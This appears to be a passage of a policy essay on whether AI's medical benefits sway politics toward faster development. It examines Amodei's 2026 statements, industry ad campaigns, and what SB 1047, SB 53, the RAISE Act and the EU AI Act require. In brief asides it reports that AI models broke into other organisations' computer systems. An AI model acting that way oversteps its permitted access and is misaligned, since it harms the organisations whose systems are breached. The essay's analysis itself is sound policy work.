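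However, the benefits Kraus describes are mostly revenue, productivity and military drones. He also attributes the change to the Trump administration's influence, competition with China and industry pressure. France is his most useful example because it changed its position before Trump's re-election. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then a French start-up, Mistral, had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that the Act could kill the company. The hope of a successful national company seems to have been enough to change France's position, without any benefit to patients. Politicians can therefore shift their attention from AI's risks to its opportunities even if the first two steps never happen.

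### Whether promoting good uses could backfire

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes want to speed up particular uses of AI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends this for forecasting tools, systems that detect dangerous pathogens and AI safety research, among other uses. The idea is close to Buterin's d/acc. One objection is that success with these tools might make AI more popular and better funded, and so speed up the development of dangerous kinds of AI too.

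Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that AI tools differ in how much they would affect the pace of AI progress. Software that helps people negotiate is peripheral to that progress. It could speed progress up by adding to the hype and attracting investment, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Tools that automate research are a greater concern, because a method that works in one field may help to automate another. For those, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the loss of time to prepare for advanced AI.

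For example, suppose that an outbreak detector would reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and that each extra year of preparation for advanced AI would reduce it by one percentage point. If enthusiasm for the detector brought advanced AI forward by a day, the lost preparation would add about 0.003 points of risk, so the detector would still be worth promoting. If it brought advanced AI forward by a week, the added risk would be about 0.019 points, nearly twice what the detector removes.

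Forethought doesn't estimate how many days of preparation might be lost because of a popular tool. It considers hype, investment and the movement of talent, but not legislation, so its answer largely leaves open the worry that such a tool could backfire politically. If lawmakers dropped a safety bill because an outbreak detector had succeeded, the damage could be much greater than the loss of a few days' preparation.

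### Benefits as political cover

*The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the AI industry, calls artificial general intelligence "the argument to end all other arguments". The institute argues that if a future system might solve almost any problem, almost any investment or present sacrifice can seem worthwhile, and governments have "an excuse to sit on their hands" about the harm that current systems do. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed the climate harm from data centres on the grounds that AI has a better chance of solving climate change than human cooperation does. The institute adds that if AI is going to make the scientific discoveries Amodei expects, someone could use the same logic to justify ending federal funding for science.

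In the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Enters the War Business*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, calls the national security case "simply a cover for these companies to concentrate even more power and funding". Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* also uses the word "cover", and gives Demis Hassabis's promise to eliminate all diseases as one example.

All of this concerns promises more than visible benefits. If the institute is right, the industry does not need to deliver any cures. Promising cures that are always ten years away might even help it more, because nobody can check such promises. The institute cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised new military abilities and reflected fears of Japanese competition. The promise was enough to win the money, though the programme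 failed by its own standards.

The word "cover" also implies a motive, which is hard to establish. Amodei often promises cures and asks for regulation in the same essay, which would be odd if the promises were meant to avoid regulation. The institute replies that warnings of catastrophe help the industry too, because they make AI look powerful and encourage a race with China. That may be true, but if promises and warnings both help the industry, almost nothing a company said could count against the theory. A testable version is that companies cite cures and defence when they oppose rules that would affect neither.

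### Amodei's post of August 2026

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and contributed to opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He wanted Amodei to present a more positive image. Baker also repeated a rumour that Amodei expected Anthropic to become the only private company in the world, which Anthropic called "complete and utter nonsense".

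Amodei replied on X on 15 August. He said regulation could either concentrate power or spread it, depending on the rules. He defended California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and said Anthropic had been "ambivalent" about SB 1047. He wanted the government to test frontier models more rigorously than other models. He also supported the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's preferred version of its plan would slow the very best models while letting competitors catch up. He also backed Hassabis's proposal for a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers.

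Amodei blamed the public's dislike of AI on a decades-old "crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies and governments of finding "some new way to screw them over", and that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not change that. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said that the promise to cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that "most people think it is deceptive". He added, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet kept their big promises.

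Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine. Until there were real achievements, he intended to avoid empty promises and be honest about the risks. He thought honesty would harm public trust no more, and perhaps less, than ignoring risks that people "instinctively understand are real".

Amodei did not cite a survey for his claim that most people think the promise is deceptive. Polls do find widespread distrust of AI, but they don't show what people think of this particular promise. In a Quinnipiac poll, for example, more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes (Fortune, 2026). Amodei also had a commercial interest in sounding candid, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its backers expected a value of $2 trillion, according to The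 Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*.

Sacks replied mainly to the part about regulation. He called a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He said it would leave models waiting for approval while China pressed ahead. Kahn answered that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars.

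According to Constantin, Amodei repeated the promise three months later in a November video for investors. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in probably less than a decade, and that a company that handled the risks well would have "the license to operate that society trusts". Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called the timetable impossible. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos made false claims about its blood tests.

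The reaction was predictable from Amodei's August post, though it came from doctors and a long-standing critic of AI companies, not the general public. Amodei may well believe his forecast, but he gave it to investors, who might find it more attractive than voters do. The AI Now Institute and Amodei could therefore both be right if promises of cures bring in money and official support while making ordinary people more suspicious.

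### Who gets the benefits

The week after Amodei's August post, Sam Altman suggested that even real cures might not be enough. He told the podcaster David Senra that some people in AI were in effect offering a cure for all disease "in exchange for people giving up their autonomy", and called this "a terrible sales pitch". The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* infers that he meant Amodei and points out that Altman had suggested a year earlier that AI might cure cancer. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because he was criticizing the exchange more than the cure.

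Others outside the companies make a similar point about who gains from AI. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners", judging by the last 20 years of technology. The writer Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that public anger would continue until people felt they would share in AI's gains. On this view, a cure that few people can afford might not help AI companies much, and even a cheap one might not reassure someone who has lost a job to AI.

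Broken promises could also harm companies that never made them. Jory Bell, who leads AI-driven biology investments at the firm Playground Global, told Transformer that companies which take large sums on a promise to cure all disease are "potentially poisoning the well". He fears that people will lose confidence in what AI can do for biology if the cures don't appear. His investments give him an interest in the field's reputation, but also a reason to notice when it is at risk. If he is right, extravagant promises could eventually leave less money for the narrow tools that have helped medicine most.

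### Wanting both the medicine and the rules

The view that benefits and caution are compatible draws on medicine, where patients want new drugs and also want them tested. People who come to depend on medical AI could likewise want the models behind it tested, especially if a serious failure might discredit the useful tools along with the dangerous ones. Kraus mentions a version of this argument when he writes that basic safeguards could prevent "Chernobyl-style disasters that undermine public trust".

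Some people with a great deal to gain from AI take this position. Emma Pierson, an AI researcher with a high genetic risk of cancer, writes in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (*The Atlantic*, 2026) that she "will wait a little longer for a cure" if waiting allows more care. She recalls that Amodei, her former mentor, warned her when she was a student against cancer-screening companies that made exaggerated claims. Amodei said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that his father's death was behind both his hurry to bring about AI's benefits and his warnings about its risks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, who usually supports faster development, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems.

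Forethought expects nearly everyone to support speeding up beneficial uses of AI, which could attract "much broader coalitions" than slowing dangerous ones. This is also a political argument for combining the two. A safety campaigner could, for example, ask for more money for cancer screening alongside compulsory tests for frontier models. But the coalition might split as soon as the two aims conflicted. A patient group that had supported both might object to the tests if they delayed a model its members were waiting for.

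### How to tell the predictions apart

Each prediction has consequences that polls, advertisements and votes could confirm or contradict.

| Prediction | Polls | Advertisements | Votes | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits build support for speed | People who learn of medical successes like AI more in general and want fewer rules for developers | Industry advertisements about patients reduce support for regulation | Lawmakers impressed by medical AI block state laws and weaken safety duties, with hospitals' support | People like medical AI more but want safety duties as much as before |
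| Results earn trust and promises do not | Trust rises after treatments reach patients, but not after announcements | Advertisements about proven treatments work, and those that promise cures fail or backfire | Lawmakers respond to proven treatments and ignore forecasts | Promises alone raise trust, or a famous AI-made cure leaves it unchanged |
| Benefits and caution are compatible | People who value medical AI also want compulsory testing, and learning of new benefits does not change that | Campaigns for safety rules also praise medical AI | Lawmakers fund medical AI and support safety duties, or exempt medicine from a pause | Learning of medical benefits reduces support for testing, or patient groups campaign against it |

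A single poll will often fit more than one prediction. If support for compulsory testing fell from 80 to 70 per cent after people read about an AI-assisted cure, most people would still want both the cure and the tests, but the cure would have made regulation less popular. Pollsters therefore need to measure how opinions change, and to ask about particular policies as well as trust in AI. Real cures could raise trust in AI companies and so make people think rules are less necessary. Amodei would then be right about trust, and supporters of acceleration would benefit.

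A survey experiment could separate these effects by showing randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers. One group might read a neutral text, another a promise that AI will cure cancer within ten years, and a third an accurate account of the melanoma vaccine, including that no frontier model designed it. Researchers would then ask them whether they trust AI companies and whether they support compulsory testing or a pause. If Amodei is right, the account of the vaccine should raise trust more than the promise does. A small effect would not refute him, though, because reading one article is very different from watching a relative recover.

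Advertisements are weaker evidence, because they show what campaigners believe will work, not whether it does. They would be stronger evidence if a group had tested several messages and kept paying for the one about patients. Votes are also hard to interpret. Transformer reports that in August Mark Zuckerberg called on the government to streamline the approval of new treatments. A lawmaker could vote to loosen drug rules in this way and still support tighter rules on frontier models.

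The timing makes the problem harder. The vaccine's success in its late-stage trial made headlines in August 2026, within weeks of the disclosures that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. If opinion moved that autumn, the vaccine and the break-ins could have pushed it in opposite directions, and an ordinary poll could not measure their separate effects.

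## Whether the disputed laws would delay the benefits

Most of the disputed measures have been published, so anyone can check much of step 3, the claim that the policy would slow frontier models down. Whether a measure would do so depends on which developers it covers, what they must do, and whether they must wait before they train or release a model.

### What the measures require

Most of these measures identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in California and New York, and 10²⁵ in the European Union.

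| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Medicine, science and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan, means of shutdown, yearly outside audit, no release at an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Mentions medicine only as a hoped-for benefit; gives way to federal contracts |
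| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan, report with each release, incident reports within 15 days | As SB 1047 |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration and a fee | Exempts academic research at New York universities |
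| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | All providers, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction and security for the largest models | Exempts purely military systems and those built only for scientific research |
| EU AI Act: medical devices | Makers of AI devices that need outside assessment | Risk management, good data, human oversight and record-keeping, from August 2028 | Applies directly to medical software |
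| Open letter of March 2023 | Laboratories training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Halt of at least six months | Leaves weaker systems alone |
| Sanders and Casar bill (2026) | Developers of "advanced" AI and of superintelligence | Pause until safety rules exist; permanent ban on superintelligence | Depends on the definitions |

Of the three state measures, only SB 1047 could have forbidden a release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without waiting for an official's approval, but the attorney general could have sued a developer that judged it badly.

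SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, contains no such ban. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, so there is no waiting period. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of the risks of using their models internally.

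The final version of New York's RAISE Act, set out in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, is nearly the same, except for one requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, owners and contacts, which should not take long to compile. But the regulator can ask for more, and a demanding one could make the filing a real obstacle.

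SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and developers kept releasing stronger models. The law did not stop Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders that April. There is no sign of a serious delay, although nobody can observe how fast the companies would have moved without the law.

The European duties apply at a lower threshold, under the July 2026 text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer whose model crosses that threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The articles that impose these duties do not require the developer to get approval before release.

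Well-known biology models fall below all these thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of data. That rule gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for a genome model roughly the size of the largest Evo 2 model, with 40 billion parameters and nine trillion letters of DNA as training data. This is about a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the Californian one.

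Biology models may grow much larger, and SB 1047 could then have covered them because it applied to any AI model above its thresholds for computation and cost. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so they would not cover a system that only designs proteins.

### Open models and university research

University researchers can rarely afford to train a frontier model, so many rely on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Critics of SB 1047 feared that the bill would make companies liable for what strangers did with these models, and that companies would stop publishing them. A medical team that had broken no rule would then be unable to retrain an open model on its own scans.

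The bill would have put almost no duties on the researchers. Someone who retrained an existing model would have become its "developer" only if the retraining used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the original developer controlled, so it would not have covered a copy on a university's computers.

The fear about companies was more reasonable, because a cautious one might well have kept its strongest model closed. The original developer had to take care over what modified copies might do and allow for later modifications in its tests. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later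 violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that means up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, plus damages.

The definition of a modified copy added to the problem. Read literally, it included retraining that cost more than $10 million but left out cheaper retraining, the kind academics do. This was probably a drafting mistake, and a company could not have relied on the literal reading, because a court might still have found that the original model had enabled the harm.

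Under SB 1047, researchers would have kept the open models they already had, along with any new ones below the thresholds. They would have lost some of the newest and strongest models, and no one knows how much that would have set back medical research. The bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly for academics. SB 53 keeps that plan, though it depends on state funding.

Later legislation mostly avoids the problem. The law firm Jones Walker says the 2025 version of the RAISE Act responds to specific criticisms of SB 1047 by omitting a "kill switch" requirement, imposing no liability on companies that modify a frontier model after training, and exempting universities. In Europe, open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risks". The objection about open models was a good reason to amend SB 1047, but it is a weak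 argument against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### What compliance costs

There are no good estimates of what companies spend on complying with SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but the revenue threshold limits how heavy the burden can be. Suppose a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue employs 20 people on compliance, at $500,000 each a year including overheads. It would spend $10 million a year, or about 2 per cent of its revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent on the same team. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of the smaller company's revenue, so it is easier to argue that the fine is too low to deter violations than that it would delay a cure.

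Time matters more than money for step 3, and complying with SB 53 takes little time. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, and the law mainly stops companies from quietly ignoring their own plans. It also accepts a system card, the technical report that companies usually publish with a new model, in place of a separate document.

SB 1047 would have taken longer to comply with. A developer would have needed a detailed safety plan and a way to shut the model down before training began, and an outside audit every year. A company complying for the first time might have lost weeks or months, though it could have reused most of the work for its next model. Legislators considered requiring audits again in SB 53 but dropped them. A California State Assembly analysis lists this among the changes made in response to opposition, along with raising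 the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The EU requires more of small developers. Nearly anyone who sells a general-purpose model there must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, however small the company is. This work is a noticeable burden for a start-up, but the company does not have to test for catastrophic risks unless its model is among the most powerful.

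### Conflicting state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that a single bad state law could stifle AI development in every state and perhaps around the world. He compares AI with nuclear power, and thinks exaggerated fears of nuclear power led to millions of early deaths from the pollution of other energy sources.

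Ng's worry makes sense for a law that restricts training. A company trains one model for the whole country, so the state where its engineers work could delay access for everyone else. But the two state laws on frontier safety do not restrict training in this way, and they hardly conflict. A developer that reports every serious incident within New York's 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* advises companies to reuse the work they did for California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that the final changes may make it easier to comply in several states.

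Both laws also let a developer report incidents under a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent. Davis Polk notes that no such standard exists yet. Congress could remove some of the duplication by creating one, without overriding either law.

State rules on particular uses of AI may conflict more than state laws on frontier models do. Fifty different rules on medical chatbots would be a nuisance for Google and could put a small health company out of business. This is a better argument for federal pre-emption than anything in SB 53, although it concerns the spread of existing tools more than the speed of frontier development.

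Pre-emption would not necessarily make development faster either. By September 2026, Congress had dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials block a model because they judge it unsafe, so the Senate draft could give companies a single set of national rules and still lead to longer delays.

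### Medical software in Europe

The EU AI Act affects patients much more directly. A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the EU usually needs an independent body to assess the software under the medical device rules. From August 2028, most such software that uses AI will also count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. (IVDs are tests on samples such as blood.) The maker will have to meet both sets of rules.

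MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, argues in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that the device rules are already rigorous, and that a second layer of rules adds paperwork and "risks slowing patient access to innovative technologies". It wanted makers to deal with AI through the device rules alone. The European Parliament had proposed something similar, but the final compromise kept both sets of rules.

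The EU made concessions, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the duties for medical devices by a year. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements can be limited where the device rules already protect people at least as well. A feature that only adds convenience will no longer make a device high-risk unless its failure could endanger someone.

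How long patients wait will depend on whether the two reviews happen together. Suppose an assessor takes 12 months to review a program that reads scans. If the same assessor checks the AI Act documents during those months, the check may add no delay. If it takes two months and starts only when the first review ends, patients wait two months longer. A shortage of assessors who understand both sets of rules would add to the wait. Taylor Wessing advises companies to combine the paperwork, which would help the reviews happen together but would not ease the shortage.

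The financial evidence is also thin. MedTech Dive reports that the European Commission expects a separate revision of the medical device rules to save about €3.3 billion a year. This figure covers those rules as a whole, so it does not measure the cost of the AI Act, though it suggests that the older rules are themselves a heavy burden. The same revision, set out in the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would also reduce the AI Act's role in medical devices. If lawmakers adopt it in time, much of the double regulation may never take effect.

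Some parts of the AI Act could help medical developers. In supervised test schemes known as sandboxes, they may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if they need it to build tools for detecting or treating disease and meet strict conditions. Some tests in real-world conditions are treated as approved if the regulator does not respond within 30 days, unless national law requires a formal decision. The Act does not cover software that a laboratory builds and uses only for scientific research, so the early stages of drug discovery should be largely unaffected.

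MedTech Europe's claim is plausible and stronger than most complaints about SB 53, but nobody can measure the delay until the duties take effect. Any estimate should also include the patients the rules protect from software that misses tumours.

### Rules for hospitals and rules for frontier developers

Europe's medical device rules could delay a cancer test by months without slowing the training of any frontier model. SB 53 could in principle slow a frontier model, but it places no requirements on hospitals or drug companies unless they train one themselves. Someone who cites a delayed cancer test as a reason to oppose SB 53 is blaming it for a delay caused by a different kind of law. Supporters of SB 53 can also go wrong if they take its lack of requirements for most hospitals as evidence that every state rule on medical chatbots is harmless.

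Both kinds of rule apply when a company builds a medical product on a general-purpose model. If the supplier keeps the model's limits secret, the medical company will struggle to show regulators that its product is safe. The AI Act requires the supplier to inform such customers about what the model can and cannot do. This duty on frontier developers could speed up a medical approval.

The laws protect defence more explicitly than medicine. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and both Californian measures do not apply where they strictly conflict with a federal contract. A model that banks and hospitals use to repair their software would not qualify for the European exemption, but the Act's duties would not stop them from using it. SB 1047 might have had more effect on a model like Mythos. The bill's definition of critical harm included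 cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage, so it would have given a developer good reason to let trusted defenders use such a model before the public could, as Anthropic did voluntarily.

### Whether a pause could spare narrow AI

A long pause would delay frontier models by design, so step 3 is harder to dispute for a pause than for any other measure. How much a pause would set back medicine and science depends largely on whether work on narrow AI could continue.

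The March 2023 letter would have allowed that, because it concerned only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. Sanders's letter of August 2026 had no such limit. His bill with Casar falls in between. Its permanent ban should not affect a program that only predicts protein shapes, because such a program does not match people across a broad range of tasks. The effect of the temporary pause is harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as "advanced" AI.

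The simplest exemption would cover all models trained with less than a set amount of computation. Inspectors would not have to decide what a model was for, and could concentrate on large data centres. SB 1047 proposed something similar, requiring the operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer meant to do so. The smallest cluster it covered could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, and at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would have escaped the rule but could still have reached the same total in about four months, so an effective pause would require monitoring smaller clusters too.

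A fixed limit also becomes less effective over time, because developers learn to train equally good models with less computation. If the amount they needed halved every year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within seven years to block equally capable models. The largest Evo 2 model would then be over the limit, and biologists would need a separate exemption.

That exemption could depend on what a model can do. Regulators could inspect the training data and check whether the model can hold a conversation or write software, neither of which Evo can do. SB 53's definition of a general-purpose model would be a reasonable starting point.

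An exemption based on a model's purpose would be easier to abuse, since a company could train a general model, call it a drug-discovery system and later sell it for other work. The EU bases its research exemption on purpose, but cheating there mainly lets a company avoid paperwork, while cheating during a pause could give it a year's lead over its rivals.

Some of the systems that supporters of acceleration most want would fail a properly applied test for narrow AI. Amodei's virtual biologist would have to read widely, write programs and plan experiments, so it would be a general-purpose model even if its makers used it only for medicine. A government could license a few such projects in secure laboratories, but that would be allowing frontier development under strict safety rules rather than pausing it.

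Exempting narrow AI could also leave one of the dangers in place. The new viruses that worried Sanders came from small genome models, which almost any exemption for narrow AI would cover. Lawmakers who wanted to keep that research but limit its misuse would need other rules, such as screening DNA orders.

Research would be harder to exempt from the moratorium on new data centres that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. The same chips can train a chatbot or analyse tumour samples, so a shortage of computing capacity would make both more expensive unless someone reserved capacity for research.

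A pause would delay some benefits even with a well-enforced exemption. Mathematicians, software defenders and doctors who use general-purpose models would have to manage with the last ones released before the pause. Many of them might hardly notice a six-month pause, but over ten years they could miss a great deal, including the broad new research techniques that Amodei hopes for. Narrow AI would probably improve more slowly too, because its developers use methods from general-purpose research.

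## How industry groups have used the argument

A campaigner can praise AI cancer tests in the hope that viewers will distrust AI laws, even though the disputed laws on frontier models would do little to delay such tests. Industry groups came close to doing this in 2023 and 2024. By 2026 their policy advertisements were mostly about China, jobs and a single national law, and their election advertisements often did not mention AI.

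### TechNet, SB 1047 and the Action Plan

TechNet, a network of technology executives, began a $25 million campaign called "AI for America" soon after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. When it announced the first advertisements, TechNet said people were already using AI to predict severe weather, defend against cyber threats and develop "life-saving vaccines and ways to detect earlier signs of cancer". The first advertisement, "What If", ran in the Washington area. A second, "This is AI", was about doctors finding cancer before it spreads, scientists forecasting dangerous weather and police preventing fraud. By February 2024 it was also running in California, Colorado, Florida and New York, according to TechNet (2024).

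TechNet made a mild policy request for a federal framework that would protect personal data, identify unintended bias, invest in training workers and keep the country competitive. Its president, Linda Moore, said it was crucial to address AI's genuine risks, but complained that too much of the debate was about "hypotheticals of what could go wrong". TechNet was trying to build goodwill towards AI more than to oppose any particular bill.

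TechNet's medical examples were narrow AI systems. One was PRISM, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which estimates a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer from age, medical history and laboratory results. It flagged 35 per cent of the people who went on to develop the disease, 6 to 18 months before their diagnosis, while the usual screening criteria catch about 10 per cent.

TechNet was among the trade groups that opposed SB 1047 later in 2024, although the bill would not have covered a system like PRISM. In an August letter opposing the bill, OpenAI focused more on the industry than on patients. It argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle frontier safety because of its importance to national security. Anthropic, which the bill would also have covered, told the governor after winning several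 amendments that the benefits of the revised bill probably outweighed its costs.

National security became more prominent in 2025. Brookings reports that the US government received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic all argued in their comments that America needed to stay ahead, though they asked for different policies. Measuring how often companies cited cures would require counting themes across all the comments, not just these three.

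### Campaigns for a national law

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes policies it says "stifle innovation", started in August 2025 with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network soon set up Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, to run ads about policy instead of candidates. The network's two leaders promised to highlight "the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

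In November 2025 Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025) reports that the group planned television and online advertisements, as well as 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. It also advertised for supporters, asking people to help the American industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reports that these advertisements had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by the start of March 2026, and that the group claimed at least 500,000 sign-ups. Some of the advertisements called for Congress to act, but neither the nonprofit nor its affiliates had explained in any detail what the national standard should contain.

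By August 2026 the group had about $50 million and had begun campaigning for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Its new message, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, was that the United States should build enough to stay ahead in AI, but without harming local residents or their surroundings. The group named Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states and praised the Texas governor's policy of making data-centre companies pay their own infrastructure costs. This praise was a concession to local complaints that promises about medicine would not have addressed.

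Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in President Trump's White House, runs a larger campaign. His Innovation Council planned to spend $100 million promoting the administration's AI agenda in the 2026 elections, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. The council wants a single set of federal rules and faster data-centre construction, and it grades members of Congress on their support. Budowich does not plan to name the donors, though Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that David Sacks backs the council's political arm.

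The council's message had moved far from medicine in one of its advertisements. Stoll's *See The Woke AI Father's Day Scenario* describes a woman asking a chatbot for help with Father's Day in New York. The chatbot replies that a new state guideline requires it to say "Non-Gestating Parents' Day". A narrator asks viewers to tell their representatives to pass Trump's national AI law. In an advertisement that the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes, Building America's Future, another group that wants a uniform federal standard, blamed "liberal states" for losing the race with China.

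| Campaign | Benefits named | Policy requested |
|---|---|---|
| AI for America (TechNet) | Earlier cancer detection, vaccines, weather warnings, defence against fraud and cyberattack | Federal framework on privacy, bias, training and competitiveness |
| Build American AI | Jobs, gains for communities, a lead over China | National standard that overrides state laws; later, support for data centres |
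| Innovation Council | A lead over China; in one advertisement, freedom from "woke" chatbots | Trump's national AI law; faster building of data centres |
| Building America's Future | Jobs, lower costs, a lead over China | One national rulebook |

Some of the material for policymakers still mentioned cures. On the day Build American AI's campaign began, the America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank close to the Trump administration, announced its own $10 million, three-year AI programme. Its policy document, the *America First AI Agenda*, says that AI is speeding up drug discovery and could help to cure diseases that kill Americans early. One of its examples is leukaemia research that an AI system generated and laboratory experiments then supported. That system, Google's AI co-scientist, runs on a general-purpose model, so the example is better evidence for frontier development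 than anything in TechNet's advertisements.

The groups may have changed their message simply because they were asking for something different. Any benefit of AI can help make people comfortable with it, but a campaign to override state laws has to explain why fifty different sets of rules are a problem. It is easier to blame state legislatures for lost jobs or a lost race with China than for a delayed cancer drug.

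### Money in the 2026 elections

The Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) compares this with what the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries have done. The super PACs spent less than half that amount on federal races, a final total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Some of the rest was left unspent or paid for policy advertising. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) lists eight states where AI money also went into state elections.

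OpenAI disclosed spending about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. The disclosure forms list sums, bills and the agencies that lobbyists contacted. They don't record what the lobbyists said, so researchers can't use them to find out how often lobbyists raised medical uses of AI, such as cancer research, with senators.

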